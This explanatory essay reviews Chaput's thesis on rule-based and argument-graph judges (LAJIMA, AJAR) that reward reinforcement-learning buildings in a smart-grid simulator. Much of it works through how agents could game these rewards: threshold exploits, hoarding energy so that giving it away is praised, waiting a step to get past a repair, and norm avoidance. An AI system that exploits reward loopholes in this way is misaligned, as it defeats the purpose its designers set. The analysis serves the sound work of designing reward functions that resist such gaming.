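The scores show how well the buildings satisfied the judges, so their meaning depends on the rules. *Logic-based rules*, an appendix to Chaput's thesis, lists them all. The following table covers three of the four judges, with amounts in watt-hours.

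| Judge | Moral | Immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability | Selling more than 100 | Buying more than 100 when over budget |
| Security of supply | Consuming more than 100 from the plant or the battery, with a comfort of at least 0.8 | Nothing |
| Environmental sustainability | Buying at most 100; selling at most 100; giving any amount; consuming any amount from the plant | Buying more than 100; selling more than 100; consuming more than 100 from the plant when over-consumption is above 30%, or from the battery when energy waste is above 30% |

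The supply judge has no rule that produces an immoral verdict, so its score is always either 0.5 or 1, and even a building with no comfort gets 0.5. High comfort is also easy to achieve, because the simulator automatically buys energy from the national grid when the local plant runs short. A building judged only on comfort could consume as much as it needed.

A high affordability score is not much harder to get. The judge is meant to stop buildings from spending too much, but a building that spends nothing and sells nothing gets only 0.5. To get 1, it has to sell more than 100 watt-hours. A building that sold a random amount between 0 and 2,500 watt-hours would pass that threshold 96% of the time. A comparison with untrained buildings would show how much of the score of nearly 1 came from learning.

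The same sale counts against sustainability, so no building can get full marks from both judges. Suppose a building buys nothing, consumes some energy from the plant and gives some away. If it also sells more than 100 watt-hours, it scores 1 on affordability and 0.75 on sustainability. If it doesn't, it scores 0.5 on affordability and 1 on sustainability. The average is higher when it sells, so the combined reward favours selling to the national grid, which the sustainability judge is meant to discourage.

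The inclusiveness judge has ten rules, none of which depends on how much energy the building moves. Four of them apply only if at least half of the buildings are excluded, meaning their comfort is below half the median. This hardly ever happens, because at most half of the buildings can be below the median. Without those four rules, the possible scores are as follows.

| Equality of comfort in the neighbourhood | Building's own comfort | Moral components | Immoral components | Score |
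|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Below 90% of the median | Buying, giving, consuming from the plant | Selling | 0.75 |
| Below 0.9 | 90% to 120% of the median | Giving | Selling | 0.5 |
| Below 0.9 | Above 120% of the median | Giving | Buying, selling, consuming from the plant | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or above | Any | None | None | 0.5 |

Chaput and colleagues thought that inclusiveness was harder to learn than the other values, but were unsure whether the cause was the learning algorithm or the rules. They noted that the inclusiveness judge had the most rules. If the experiments used the rules as printed, the rules are enough to explain the difficulty. A neighbourhood in which everyone was equally comfortable would score 0.5, about the same as the trained buildings. To reach 0.75, a building has to be less comfortable than its neighbours while the neighbourhood remains unequal. A building could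 therefore raise its inclusiveness score by making itself less comfortable, and would lose the gain if the neighbourhood became equal.

All of these faults are visible in about a page of rules, which is a point in favour of symbolic judges. They would be much harder to find in a neural network that had learned to score fairness. But somebody has to work out what the rules imply together, and Chaput and colleagues did not test whether people without programming experience could do this.

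### The trouble with thresholds

Most of the rules compare a quantity with a fixed limit, and Chaput describes one problem this causes for learning. Suppose a rule approves of a building's consumption if it is no more than 10% above the average. A building that is 20% above the average tries an action that brings it down to 12%. This is better, but the verdict is the same, so the building has no reason to prefer the new action or to go further in that direction. A mathematical formula would reward the improvement. For example, if the average is 1,000 watt-hours and the reward is 1,100 minus consumption, the reward rises from −100 to −20.

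One remedy Chaput suggests is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A fuzzy rule might treat consumption as fully moral up to 10% above the average and not moral at all at 30% or more above it, with a steady decline in between. Under this rule, the building's verdict would improve from 0.5 to 0.9.

LAJIMA's scoring rule can also raise the score more for a tiny gift of energy than for a large cut in grid purchases. Suppose a household consumes some energy from the plant, buys 500 watt-hours from the national grid, and neither sells nor gives any away. The sustainability judge returns two moral verdicts, for consuming from the plant and for not selling, and one immoral verdict for the purchase, so the score is 2/3. Cutting the purchase to 101 watt-hours leaves the score at 2/3, but if the household keeps buying 500 and gives away one watt-hour, it gains a third moral verdict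 and the score rises to 3/4.

An agent can also take advantage of thresholds by spreading its conduct over many steps, like the building described earlier that buys 100 watt-hours every hour. LAJIMA's scoring rule reduces that building's advantage but does not remove it. Suppose one household buys 100 watt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day, and another buys 500 in one hour and none for the rest of the day. If both also consume some energy from the plant each hour and neither sells or gives any, the first household's sustainability scores for the day add up to 24 and the second's to about 23.7, even though the first buys almost five times as much.

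This weakness comes from a feature that Chaput and colleagues present as an advantage. Designers only have to write rules for judging the current step, and the agent learns when a small sacrifice now will bring a larger reward later. The rules are much simpler to write, but the judge cannot detect a pattern that is objectionable only as a whole. Designers could not simply add a daily limit, because none of the building's eleven observations records how much energy it bought earlier in the day.

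The same limit also affects buildings very differently. In an example from the 2023 article, a household needs 1,007 watt-hours in a particular hour and a school needs 122,784. The limit of 100 would cover about a tenth of the household's need but less than a thousandth of the school's, so it would practically ban the school from buying.

A building can also get energy from the national grid without triggering the rule on purchases. When buildings request more energy than the local plant has, the simulator automatically buys the difference and records it as over-consumption. The sustainability judge flags this only if over-consumption exceeds 30%. A household that wants 500 watt-hours when the plant has run out can therefore request them from the plant, and the verdict is moral as long as over-consumption stays within the limit. Designers could close this loophole by recording how much energy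 the simulator bought for each building and counting that amount as a purchase.

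## Writing a judge as a graph of arguments

In LAJIMA, designers who think of a new exception have to rewrite the condition of the rule it limits. With an argument graph, they can add the exception as a new argument, with an arrow to the argument it defeats, without changing the existing rules. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to build judges for the smart grid. *Using argumentation to design reward functions* (Chaput, 2023) suggests that making conflicts between arguments explicit can also reduce reward gaming.

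### Which arguments survive

The theory behind these judges comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores what arguments are about and considers only which arguments attack which others. The theory follows the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, in that an argument is worth accepting if every objection to it has an answer.

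*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives an example with three arguments about a building:

- A: The building did not consume too much.
- B: The building consumed more than the average.
- C: The building had been short of energy for several steps.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. If a judge dropped every argument that had an attacker, only C would remain. But C attacks the only argument against A, so there is a good case for keeping A too.

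A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in the set attacks any argument in the set. A set *defends* an argument if, for each of that argument's attackers, something in the set attacks the attacker. In the example, {A, C} is conflict-free, {A, B} is not, and {C} defends A. Every set, even the empty one, defends an argument that has no attackers.

The grounded extension is the result of starting with the empty set and repeatedly working out what the current set defends:

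1. The empty set defends only C, since nothing attacks C.
2. The set {C} defends C and also A, because A's only attacker is B and C attacks B.
3. The set {A, C} defends A and C again. It does not defend B, because that would take an attack on C.

The third step adds no arguments, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest S for which F(S) = S.

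Suppose instead that the building had not been short of energy. C would be false, so the judge would leave it out. Nothing would then attack B, and the grounded extension would be {B}. The building consumes the same amount in both cases, but A is in the grounded extension only if a shortage excuses that consumption.

The grounded extension leaves out two arguments that attack each other unless another argument in it defends one of them. In Dung's example, two countries are at war, and a speaker from the first says the second is blocking negotiations by not recognising the first country's government. A speaker from the second replies that the first country doesn't recognise theirs either. Each argument attacks the other, and the empty set defends neither, so the grounded extension is empty. If the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist one, this attacks the reply. Nothing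 attacks the new argument, so the grounded extension now contains both of the first speaker's arguments.

A designer who draws arrows in both directions between two arguments may therefore lose both. Alcaraz warns about this, as well as longer cycles and arguments that attack themselves. For such graphs he recommends *preferred* extensions, which are conflict-free sets that defend all their members and cannot be enlarged without losing one of those properties. The two speakers' opening arguments have two preferred extensions, one for each side, so a judge would need a way to choose between them. AJAR uses the grounded extension because every graph has exactly one and a program can compute it in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks.

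### How AJAR judges an action

AJAR adds two things to Dung's graphs. Each argument has a condition that is true or false in the current situation, and each counts for the action (a *pro* argument), against it (a *con* argument) or neither way (a neutral argument). Neutral arguments affect the verdict only by attacking other arguments. C could be neutral, since having been short of energy may excuse high consumption but isn't a merit.

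AJAR adapts its graphs from a framework by Amgoud and Prade for choosing between decisions. An AJAR judge only has to grade an action that the building has already taken, so it doesn't need the part that compares options. It judges each building at each step as follows:

1. A program collects the state of the neighbourhood and every building's action. It works out useful figures, such as average comfort and the gap between the most and least comfortable buildings.
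2. Each judge removes the arguments whose conditions are false, along with their attacks.
3. The judge computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
4. A scoring function turns the surviving pro and con arguments into a number, for example the share that are pro.
5. AJAR combines the judges' numbers into one reward.

The filtering has to come before the grounded extension is computed, because otherwise a false argument could defeat a true one. Filtering also lets designers grade the size of an excess. Suppose a graph has separate arguments for consuming 10%, 20% and 30% more than the average. A building that is 27% above the average makes the first two true. If it cuts back to 19%, only the first remains true, and the verdict can improve. A cut to 21% would change nothing, so the threshold problem of the LAJIMA rules is smaller but still present.

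*Weighted* graphs, in which a weak attack lowers an argument's strength instead of removing the argument, might reduce it further. A judge could then express that a building did well but not well enough. In *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, a talk on explaining the behaviour of ethically aligned agents, Chaput (2026) announced a project to rebuild AJAR with a graded method of this kind.

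*Argumentation graphs*, an appendix to Chaput's thesis, gives an example of a case for the affordability judge. A building has bought a lot of energy and is very comfortable. It still has a positive money balance and has not over-consumed from the local plant.

| Argument | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Over-consume" by 10%, 20% or 30% | False | Removed, along with the attacks on "Good comfort" |
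| "Bad comfort" | False | Removed, along with the attack on "Positive payoff" |
| "Not buy energy" | False | Removed |
| "Buy energy", at several levels | True | Defeated by "Good comfort" and "Positive payoff" |
| "Average comfort", "Good comfort", "Positive payoff" | True | Kept |
| "Bias", apparently a default | True | Kept, because its attacker, "Buy energy 4", is out |

Two of the graph's three pro arguments survive and no con arguments do, so the building gets a high reward. If it had over-consumed by 15%, the first "Over-consume" argument would have been true and defeated "Good comfort". The building would then have needed its positive balance to excuse the purchases.

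Unlike LAJIMA's affordability judge, this one rewards a building for not buying energy. But if the building is comfortable, the judge doesn't count a large purchase against it, whether or not it needed that much energy to be comfortable.

### Why each value has its own graph

Systems that use argumentation to reason about values usually put all the arguments in one graph. *Value-based Argumentation*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes frameworks in which each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

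In the earlier example of the hospital that buys from the national grid in a shortage, one argument defends the purchase on grounds of comfort, and another attacks it on grounds of sustainability. The attack fails for an audience that ranks comfort above sustainability and succeeds for one that ranks sustainability higher.

In AJAR, an argument in one value's graph cannot attack an argument in another's. This lets designers add or remove a value without working out how its arguments affect those of the other values. If designers had four values with ten arguments each and added a fifth with ten more, a single graph would require them to consider 400 pairs of new and existing arguments, with a possible attack in either direction. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* argues that separate graphs suit a judge, while a single graph suits an agent that has to make a decision,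 because it forces designers to think through these interactions.

The separation between judges is incomplete. The judge for security of supply covers comfort, but the affordability judge's graph also contains an argument that excuses purchases made for comfort. If designers removed the supply judge because society no longer cared about security of supply, they would also have to find and delete that argument, or the affordability judge would go on excusing those purchases.

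Separate graphs also leave conflicts between values unresolved. In the hospital's case, the sustainability judge and the supply judge might reach opposite verdicts, and neither could answer the other's arguments. The outcome would depend on how AJAR combined their scores.

### What full information costs

A judge needs data from the other buildings to work out whether a building consumed more than the average. AJAR's judges, unlike LAJIMA's, therefore receive the state of the whole neighbourhood. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* calls them "sort of 'omniscient'".

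The judges run in something like a central controller, so households still can't see their neighbours' data. But the controller receives every household's hourly energy use, which may show when people are at home. Some residents would probably refuse to share this, and the thesis leaves open how much privacy is worth giving up for better judgements. Designers could restrict each judge to one building's observations, but would then lose any argument that needs more data, such as B.

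A compromise may be possible because many of these comparisons need only an average. Each building could run its own copy of the judges, using its own data and a few neighbourhood figures. A trusted program would still have to compute those figures.

Judging conduct over time requires still more data. AJAR's judges receive a state that covers an action and its consequences, which the thesis calls a very limited history. To judge a building that buys energy at one step and gives it away later, designers would have to keep a log of each building's past actions.

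### Hoarding energy in order to give it away

The thesis illustrates reward gaming with a fictional building that stores a lot of energy at one step and gives it away at the next. Its rewards from the judge alternate between 0.2 for hoarding and 0.8 for generosity. If energy was scarce when the building stored it, giving it away relieves a shortage that the building helped to cause.

Whether this pays depends on what else the building could do. Suppose it can earn 0.45 at every step by using what it needs and storing little. Hoarding then costs it 0.25 at the first step and gains it 0.35 at the second. With discount factor γ, the later gain is worth 0.35γ, so hoarding pays if

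0.35γ > 0.25, or γ > 5/7 ≈ 0.71

At a common setting such as 0.9 or 0.99, a building that finds this cycle has reason to repeat it.

The active arguments explain the alternation, which someone who saw only the rewards might notice but not understand. "Stored too much energy" is active at each low reward and "gave a lot of energy" at each high one, so the building is rewarded for giving away energy it has just stored.

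AJAR's software keeps some of the records needed for this. According to its documentation, *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, each judge stores which arguments were active at the latest step and the proportion of all steps at which each was active. The proportions alone would not expose the cycle, because both arguments would also be active half the time if a building hoarded throughout the first half of a simulation and gave energy away throughout the second. Someone has to save the record for each step to see the order of events.

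In the documentation, an argument is active only if it is in the grounded extension. If another argument defeats "gave a lot of energy", the record looks the same as if the building had given nothing. A log meant to explain why a generous act earned little reward should therefore also record which conditions were true.

People also have to read the log. A simulation of 101 buildings over 10,000 steps produces about a million verdicts from each judge. A program could search them for alternating arguments, but a household that stores solar power at noon and shares it in the evening would show a similar pattern, so a person would still have to decide which buildings were gaming the reward.

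According to the thesis, arguments and arrows should be easier for non-programmers to follow than written rules. It cites MYCIN, a medical expert system that doctors found hard to understand even though it could list the rules behind its advice. The thesis did not test whether graphs are easier to understand. The project that Chaput announced in 2026 includes plans to explain rewards through a dialogue with the user and to design an experiment on how well non-specialists understand AJAR's judgements.

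### Repairing the judge, and getting round the repair

To stop the hoarding, the thesis proposes a new argument, "hoarded at the previous step", which attacks the praise for giving. If giving then earns a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the building still loses 0.25 by hoarding but gains only 0.05 by giving, so the cycle lowers its total reward at every discount factor.

| Repeated behaviour | Rewards | Average, without discounting |
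|---|---|---|
| Steady use | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hoard, give, before the repair | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Hoard, give, after the repair | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Hoard, wait, give, after the repair | 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 | 0.48 |

With discounting, the average for the repaired cycle is below 0.35, because the lower reward comes first.

The repair works only if the new argument defeats enough of the pro arguments. Suppose the score is the share of surviving arguments that are pro, and the original 0.8 came from four pro arguments and one con. If the new argument defeated one of the four, the score for giving would fall only to 0.75. The cycle would average 0.475, and hoarding would still be worthwhile for a building with a γ of 0.9. To bring the score down to 0.5, the new argument would have to defeat three of the four.

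Even then, the building can get around the repair by waiting one step, as in the last row of the table. It hoards, behaves normally for a step without using the stored energy, and then gives it away. By then, "hoarded at the previous step" is false, so the judge removes that argument and gives full praise again. The gain now comes two steps after the loss, so the building comes out ahead if 0.35γ² > 0.25, or γ is above about 0.85.

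A building in the simulator might take longer to discover this cycle, because it can observe how full its battery is but not when it was charging. Giving might earn 0.5 or 0.8 even when the building's observations are the same. But it also observes the hour, so it could learn a timetable, such as hoarding at one o'clock, waiting at two and giving at three.

Designers could make the argument cover more of the past. If the building gives n steps after hoarding, the cycle yields a net gain when 0.35γⁿ > 0.25. With γ = 0.9, this holds for delays of up to three steps, so the argument would have to cover the previous three steps. With γ = 0.99, it would have to cover 33, which is more than a day of hourly steps.

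An argument that depends on storage so far in the past would also count against a household that stores solar power at noon for its neighbours to use in the evening. Designers could add another argument, "energy was plentiful when the building stored it", which would attack the argument about hoarding and restore the praise, just as C restores A. But the judges would then need a record of past supply as well as past storage, and buildings could look for ways to make the new exception apply.

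Another possibility is to lower the reward for hoarding from 0.2 to 0.1. The loss would then be 0.35, and a single later gift could not make up for it, however long the building waited. This change needs no memory. But a building that could split its hoard into two gifts, each large enough for full praise, would earn 0.1 for hoarding and 0.8 for each gift, an average of about 0.57. Buildings with a good reason to store energy would also get the lower reward.

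Chaput did not test the proposed repair. The thesis's experiments with AJAR varied the scoring function, the method of combining scores, the active judges, the size of the neighbourhood and the pattern of energy needs, but none added an argument to stop an exploit that the buildings had learned. A direct test would be to train buildings until some hoarded, add the argument, and train them again to see whether they returned to steady use or learned to wait.

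## Turning several verdicts into one reward

In AJAR, a scoring function turns each judge's surviving arguments into a score, and an aggregation function merges the scores into one reward. The argument graphs record which arguments count for or against an action, but not how many merits outweigh an objection or whether fairness can make up for waste. Designers decide this when they choose the two functions. Each function is therefore another proxy, which an agent may be able to exploit even if every argument in the graphs is sound.

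### Five ways to score the surviving arguments

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* compares five scoring functions. All of them count arguments in the grounded extension, the set of arguments that survive attack. Let p and c be the numbers of pro and con arguments in that set, and P and C the numbers in the whole graph.

- *simple*: p / (p + c), or 0.5 if both are zero
- *diff*: p/P − c/C
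- *ratio*: (p² − c²) / m, where m is the largest value of p + c so far
- *grad*: 0.5 + 0.5 × p/P − 0.5 × c/C
- *offset*: (1 + p) / (1 + c), or 1 if that is lower

The table applies them to a graph with four pro and two con arguments. For *ratio*, it assumes that m is 4.

| Function | 3 pro, 0 con | 4 pro, 0 con | 2 pro, 2 con | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *simple* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *diff* | 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
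| *ratio* | 2.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *grad* | 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| *offset* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With *simple*, a building that has one merit and no objections gets the maximum score, so it has no reason to earn the other three merits. Similarly, a building with no merits scores 0 whether it faces one objection or two, so it gains nothing by removing one of two objections.

*Offset* solves the problem at the bottom of the scale, where one objection gives 1/2 and two give 1/3. But its cap gives good actions the same reward even when some are better than others. The thesis mentions this for actions without objections, though the cap applies whenever there are at least as many merits as objections. A building can therefore cancel each objection by earning one easy merit, and an action with no arguments for or against it gets the full reward.

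Every extra merit or objection changes both *diff* and *grad*, which are the same measure on different scales: *grad* is (1 + *diff*)/2. Their weakness is that the building is scored against a total it may be unable to reach. If two of the four pro arguments can never be true together, the best possible *grad* score is 0.875. Each argument's weight also depends on the size of the graph. With two con arguments, each objection lowers *grad* by 0.25. If designers add a third to close a loophole, each lowers it by only 0.17, so the existing objections count for less than before.

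In *Source code for ajar.judgment*, the *grad* function always returns 0.5 if the graph has no pro arguments or no con arguments. A judge with only pro arguments, like LAJIMA's judge for security of supply, would therefore always give the same reward, and the agent could not learn from it.

*Ratio* was meant to avoid unreachable totals by comparing the building's counts of merits and objections with m, the largest number of arguments that have been active together. But the formula in both the thesis and the code squares the counts but not m. Three merits and no objections therefore score 3 if m is 3, and 1.5 if all six arguments have been active at once. Two objections alone can score −2. This is probably a mistake, because the introduction to the code describes rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing by m² would at least keep the score between −1 and 1.

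The meaning of a *ratio* score also changes during training. Whenever m rises, the same behavior earns a smaller reward or penalty, while the agent's Q-values still reflect the old scale. The code keeps one maximum for the whole function, so all the judges and buildings in a simulation share it. An unusual action by the school could reduce the reward of every well-behaved household.

The choice of function can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose one action has four merits and one objection, and another has one merit and no objections. *Simple* scores them 0.8 and 1, while *grad* scores them 0.75 and 0.625. The two functions would train opposite behaviour from the same judge's graph and the same surviving arguments. Which ranking is better depends on how serious the objection is, and none of the five functions accounts for that.

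Counting arguments equally also causes trouble when a graph has separate arguments for different degrees of over-consumption. If designers add finer grades just to measure over-consumption more precisely, a building far above the average will face more objections, and *simple* will give over-consumption more weight against the building's merits. The thesis suggests that a judge with a weighted graph could instead score an action by the total weight of the surviving pro arguments minus that of the surviving con arguments. Designers would then have to state how much each argument matters.

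### Average, minimum and weighted random selection

Suppose three judges give a building scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.6, a fairly high reward for a building that almost entirely neglects one value. Raising any one of the scores by 0.1 increases the average by the same amount, so the agent has reason to work on whichever value is easiest to satisfy.

The reward is the minimum, 0.1, so the building can raise it only by improving on the value with the lowest score. Chaput bases this rule on the Aristotelian principle of choosing the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral. When the lowest score rises above another, that other score becomes the reward, so the agent should eventually learn every value.

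But Chaput noticed that the minimum could get stuck. If a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2, the reward stays at 0.2 however much the building improves elsewhere. The building could also let its other scores fall to 0.2 without lowering its reward. LAJIMA's inclusiveness judge would cause a milder version of this, because it gives only 0.5 when comfort is equal across the neighbourhood. Under the minimum, buildings in such a neighbourhood would have no incentive to raise any other score above 0.5.

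Chaput's remedy is *weighted random* selection, which draws one of the scores at random as the reward, with probabilities proportional to each score's distance from 1. The distances here are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the program draws 0.1 with probability 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, 0.8 with probability 0.17 and 0.9 with probability 0.08. The agent gets some feedback on every value, but most often on the one with the lowest score.

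Under this method, raising a high score can lower the average reward, a flaw that the thesis does not discuss. The raised score becomes less likely to be drawn, and the lowest score becomes more likely. This matters because a Q-learner's estimates depend on the average of the rewards it draws, which is 0.28 in this example.

| Scores | Average | Minimum | Weighted random, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
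| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last three rows, one judge's score is stuck at 0.2, which is the case the method was designed for. The agent does best by keeping its other two scores at about 0.7. If it raises both to 1, its mean reward halves, to the same value it would get if both fell to 0.2. The formula also fails when every score is 1, because it then divides zero by zero. It can produce negative probabilities when *ratio* supplies a score above 1.

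Multiplying the scores would avoid the stuck minimum without any randomness. *FairDICE* (2025), which covers agents that learn to balance several objectives from recorded data, notes that weighted sums fail to capture trade-offs such as fairness. It lists several alternatives, including Nash social welfare, which is based on a product. The cube root of the product is 0.37, 0.46 and 0.58 for the last three rows of the table. Every improvement raises it, and improvements to the lowest score raise it most, but a single score of 0 would still make it 0, whatever the other scores were.

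Chaput mentions *leximin*, which compares the lowest scores first and moves on to the next lowest if they tie. Leximin would rank the last row above the two before it. But researchers have mostly studied such rules for choosing between options, and AJAR needs a number that an agent can add up over time.

It also matters when the rewards are merged. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes merging them at every step, which treats each step as a separate trade-off, from merging the totals for a whole run. Suppose one building scores 1 for comfort and 0 for sustainability at one step, and the reverse at the next. Another scores 0.4 for both values at both steps. If the program takes the minimum at each step, as AJAR does, the first building gets 0 in total and the second gets 0.8. If it added up each value before taking the minimum, the first would get 1 and the second still 0.8. AJAR's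 minimum therefore discourages a household from using grid power to cook dinner and making up for it at noon. With an average, it makes no difference whether the program merges the values before or after adding up the steps.

In Alcaraz's description of AJAR, the task reward is another input to the aggregation function, so its scale also matters. If the function takes the minimum, a robot that loses 1 point at every step until it finishes its task would receive −1 at each of those steps, whatever scores between 0 and 1 the judges gave. If it takes the average, a large enough task reward would outweigh the judges' scores. Ethical embedding addresses this problem by calculating a weight.

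### What the AJAR experiments found

Chaput tested AJAR with every scoring and aggregation function, using the same neighbourhoods and schedules for adding and removing judges as in the LAJIMA experiments. Each scenario had 10 runs. The final score, again the average reward across buildings, was above 0.9 for every combination of functions in every scenario.

The buildings reached these scores with learning settings that Chaput had not tuned for the new rewards. This is good evidence that agents can learn from argument-based judges, but not that the judges were right. A score above 0.9 requires more under some combinations than others. With *simple* and the minimum, each judge's score must average more than 0.9, while with *offset* a building can get the maximum score despite several objections.

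*Simple*, *grad* and *offset* gave slightly higher scores than *diff* and *ratio*, but this does not show that they trained better behaviour, because the functions can score the same conduct differently. For three merits out of four and no objections, *simple* and *offset* give 1, *grad* gives 0.875 and *diff* gives 0.75. *Grad* is higher than *diff* for any imperfect conduct, so a neighbourhood that behaved identically under both would appear to do better under *grad*.

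A fair comparison must assess every method's results in the same way. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) does this for language models that learn from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. One model marks each answer against the criteria, and three methods combine the same kind of marks into a reward. A larger model then evaluates the results of all three. Chaput could similarly have trained buildings with each function and assessed them all with one function, or with direct measurements such as comfort and grid purchases.

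The experiments also compared two closely related learning algorithms, Q-DSOM and Q-SOM. Q-DSOM did better in most experiments, with a p-value below 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶. A p-value that small makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Except with *ratio*, no score can exceed 1, so two scores above 0.9 differ by less than 0.1.

### Judges that reason about the reward

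Chaput suggests that the judges might negotiate a reward that would help the agent learn, instead of applying a fixed formula. If the sustainability judge noticed a building repeating the same mistake, it could ask the other judges to let its score dominate for a while. If the building stopped making progress on sustainability, the judge could step aside so that the building learned the other values first.

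Another suggestion is to add a higher judge that would take the other judges' scores as input and apply ethical principles to them. This would restore the stage of Ethicaa that LAJIMA left out, and could settle cases like the hospital that is short of energy. The higher judge could also consider a building's whole history and give a modest reward for a good action if the building had done better before.

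*Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of Chaput's thesis, compares this to teaching with a curriculum. The judges would accept partial success at first and gradually ask for more. Chaput built none of these systems, and they could create new ways to game the reward. If judges mark a building more generously when it performs poorly, it may earn more by continuing to perform poorly. The judging would then be riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

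### Sending the agent every reward

Every way of merging scores gives some very different situations the same reward. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, another chapter of the thesis, calls these cases collisions. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 1 and 0, and 0.2 and 0.2 have the same minimum as 0.2 and 0.8.

Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, add that merging leaves ethical choices to engineers, makes behaviour harder to explain and cannot follow changes in people's preferences. They therefore removed the aggregation step from AJAR and sent each agent all four scores. Their method works as follows:

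1. In a training phase, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each moral value. It explores with five profiles. One weights the four values equally, and each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and divides the remaining 0.1 among the rest. The agent tries its actions about equally often, so that their Q-values are comparable.
2. The agent then stops learning. In each situation, it discards any action that is no better than some other action on any value and worse on at least one.
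3. It expresses each remaining Q-value as a percentage of what the action would have earned with perfect rewards. The user has set a minimum percentage for each value. If any action meets all four, the agent acts on its own, and chooses the acceptable action with the highest total.
4. If no action meets them all, the situation is a *dilemma*. The user picks an action and sets the range of conditions, called a *context*, in which the agent should repeat that choice.

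The Q-values below come from Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*. The percentages assume that perfect rewards would have produced a Q-value of 6 for each moral value.

| Action | Q-values | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 3.5, 3 | 50, 67, 58, 50 |
| B | 1, 2, 3.5, 3 | 17, 33, 58, 50 |
| C | 5, 3, 2.5, 3 | 83, 50, 42, 50 |

The agent discards B because A is at least as good on every value and better on two. If the user's minimums are 50%, 75%, 50% and 60%, neither A nor C is acceptable and the agent asks the user. If the minimums are 50%, 60%, 50% and 50%, it takes A without asking. The user might tell the agent to repeat a choice whenever the time is between six and nine o'clock and the neighbourhood has 2,000 to 5,000 watt-hours available.

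Chaput added the minimums because a simpler definition of a dilemma turned out to cover every situation. Under that definition, a situation was a dilemma if no single action was best on every value. For example, an action with Q-values of 0.9 for all four values would not be best on every value if another action had 0.900001 for the first and 0 for the others, because the second action scores slightly higher on the first value.

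In a test over 10,000 steps, one of the researchers played the user and had to settle 42 dilemmas, most of them in the first 50 steps. The minimums were set so high that every step was a dilemma, and the system used the contexts to settle the rest. Discarding inferior and nearly identical actions reduced the choice from 45 actions to about 4 on average. The test shows that one expert could use the system without constant interruptions, but not that an ordinary household could. Choosing sensible minimums may be particularly difficult for people who don't know what the agent can achieve.

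Chaput and colleagues also ran 20 automatic policies with randomly chosen weights for the four values. Each scored almost perfectly on at least one value, but all scored only about 0.2 on environmental sustainability. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier minimum scores above 0.9, which required a high score from every judge. Unlike the earlier agents, these chose from a fixed set of actions, and Chaput and colleagues attributed the low scores to insufficient exploration. Scoring each value separately revealed a weakness that an average could have hidden.

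Separate rewards only partly remove the aggregation function as a source of gaming. The agent still adds up Q-values when it chooses between acceptable actions, and each judge still needs a scoring function, which was simple in the thesis's experiments. Because the agent stops learning after the training phase, it can't discover new exploits while in use, but repairing a judge also has no effect on the agent until designers retrain it.

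The simulator's current software supports both approaches. According to *Argumentation-based reward functions*, part of its documentation, users can add a component that averages the judges' scores, or leave it out if their learning algorithm accepts several rewards.

### Whether users could switch off a value

In the thesis, Chaput asks whether users who settle dilemmas could make an agent ignore a moral value altogether, whether designers should allow this, and how they could prevent it.

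The method makes it fairly easy for a user to disregard inclusiveness. If the user sets its minimum to 0%, it will never cause a dilemma. It still has a little influence, because the agent counts it in the total when several actions are acceptable. But the user can remove even that by setting the other minimums so high that every situation is a dilemma, defining one context that covers all conditions, and choosing an action that leaves the neighbours short. The agent will then repeat that action indefinitely.

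There is a good case for letting a household decide whether to ignore affordability, since that mostly affects its own members, who pay the bill, but ignoring inclusiveness mostly affects other people. The thesis treats user control as an advantage of the method because people have different values. This argument is much weaker when the user's choice harms only other people.

A regulator could require a minimum of, say, 50% for inclusiveness. But in this method, a minimum only determines when the agent has to ask the user, who may still choose an action that falls below it. To make the minimum binding, designers would have to remove such actions from the user's options, much as a normative supervisor does. They would also need a rule for shortages in which no available action reaches 50%.

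## Agents that bring about the exceptions to a norm

Most norms have exceptions. If an agent can bring about an exception, it can do what the norm otherwise forbids without violating it, and a judge that only counts violations will miss this. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this behaviour *norm avoidance*. The agent follows the formal rules of a norm but exploits loopholes to get around its purpose.

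People also bring about the exceptions to norms. Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and Alcaraz attributes the rise partly to people who wanted a permitted reason to go outside. Someone who already had a dog, or would have wanted one anyway, took the same walks but was not avoiding the norm.

An exception that applies *suspends* the norm. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what the norm forbids, but this is a *violation* only if the norm is in force. Alcaraz expresses the difference with two signals. C is −1 if the agent fails to comply and 0 otherwise. D is −1 if an exception suspends the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is then

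V = min(0, C − D)

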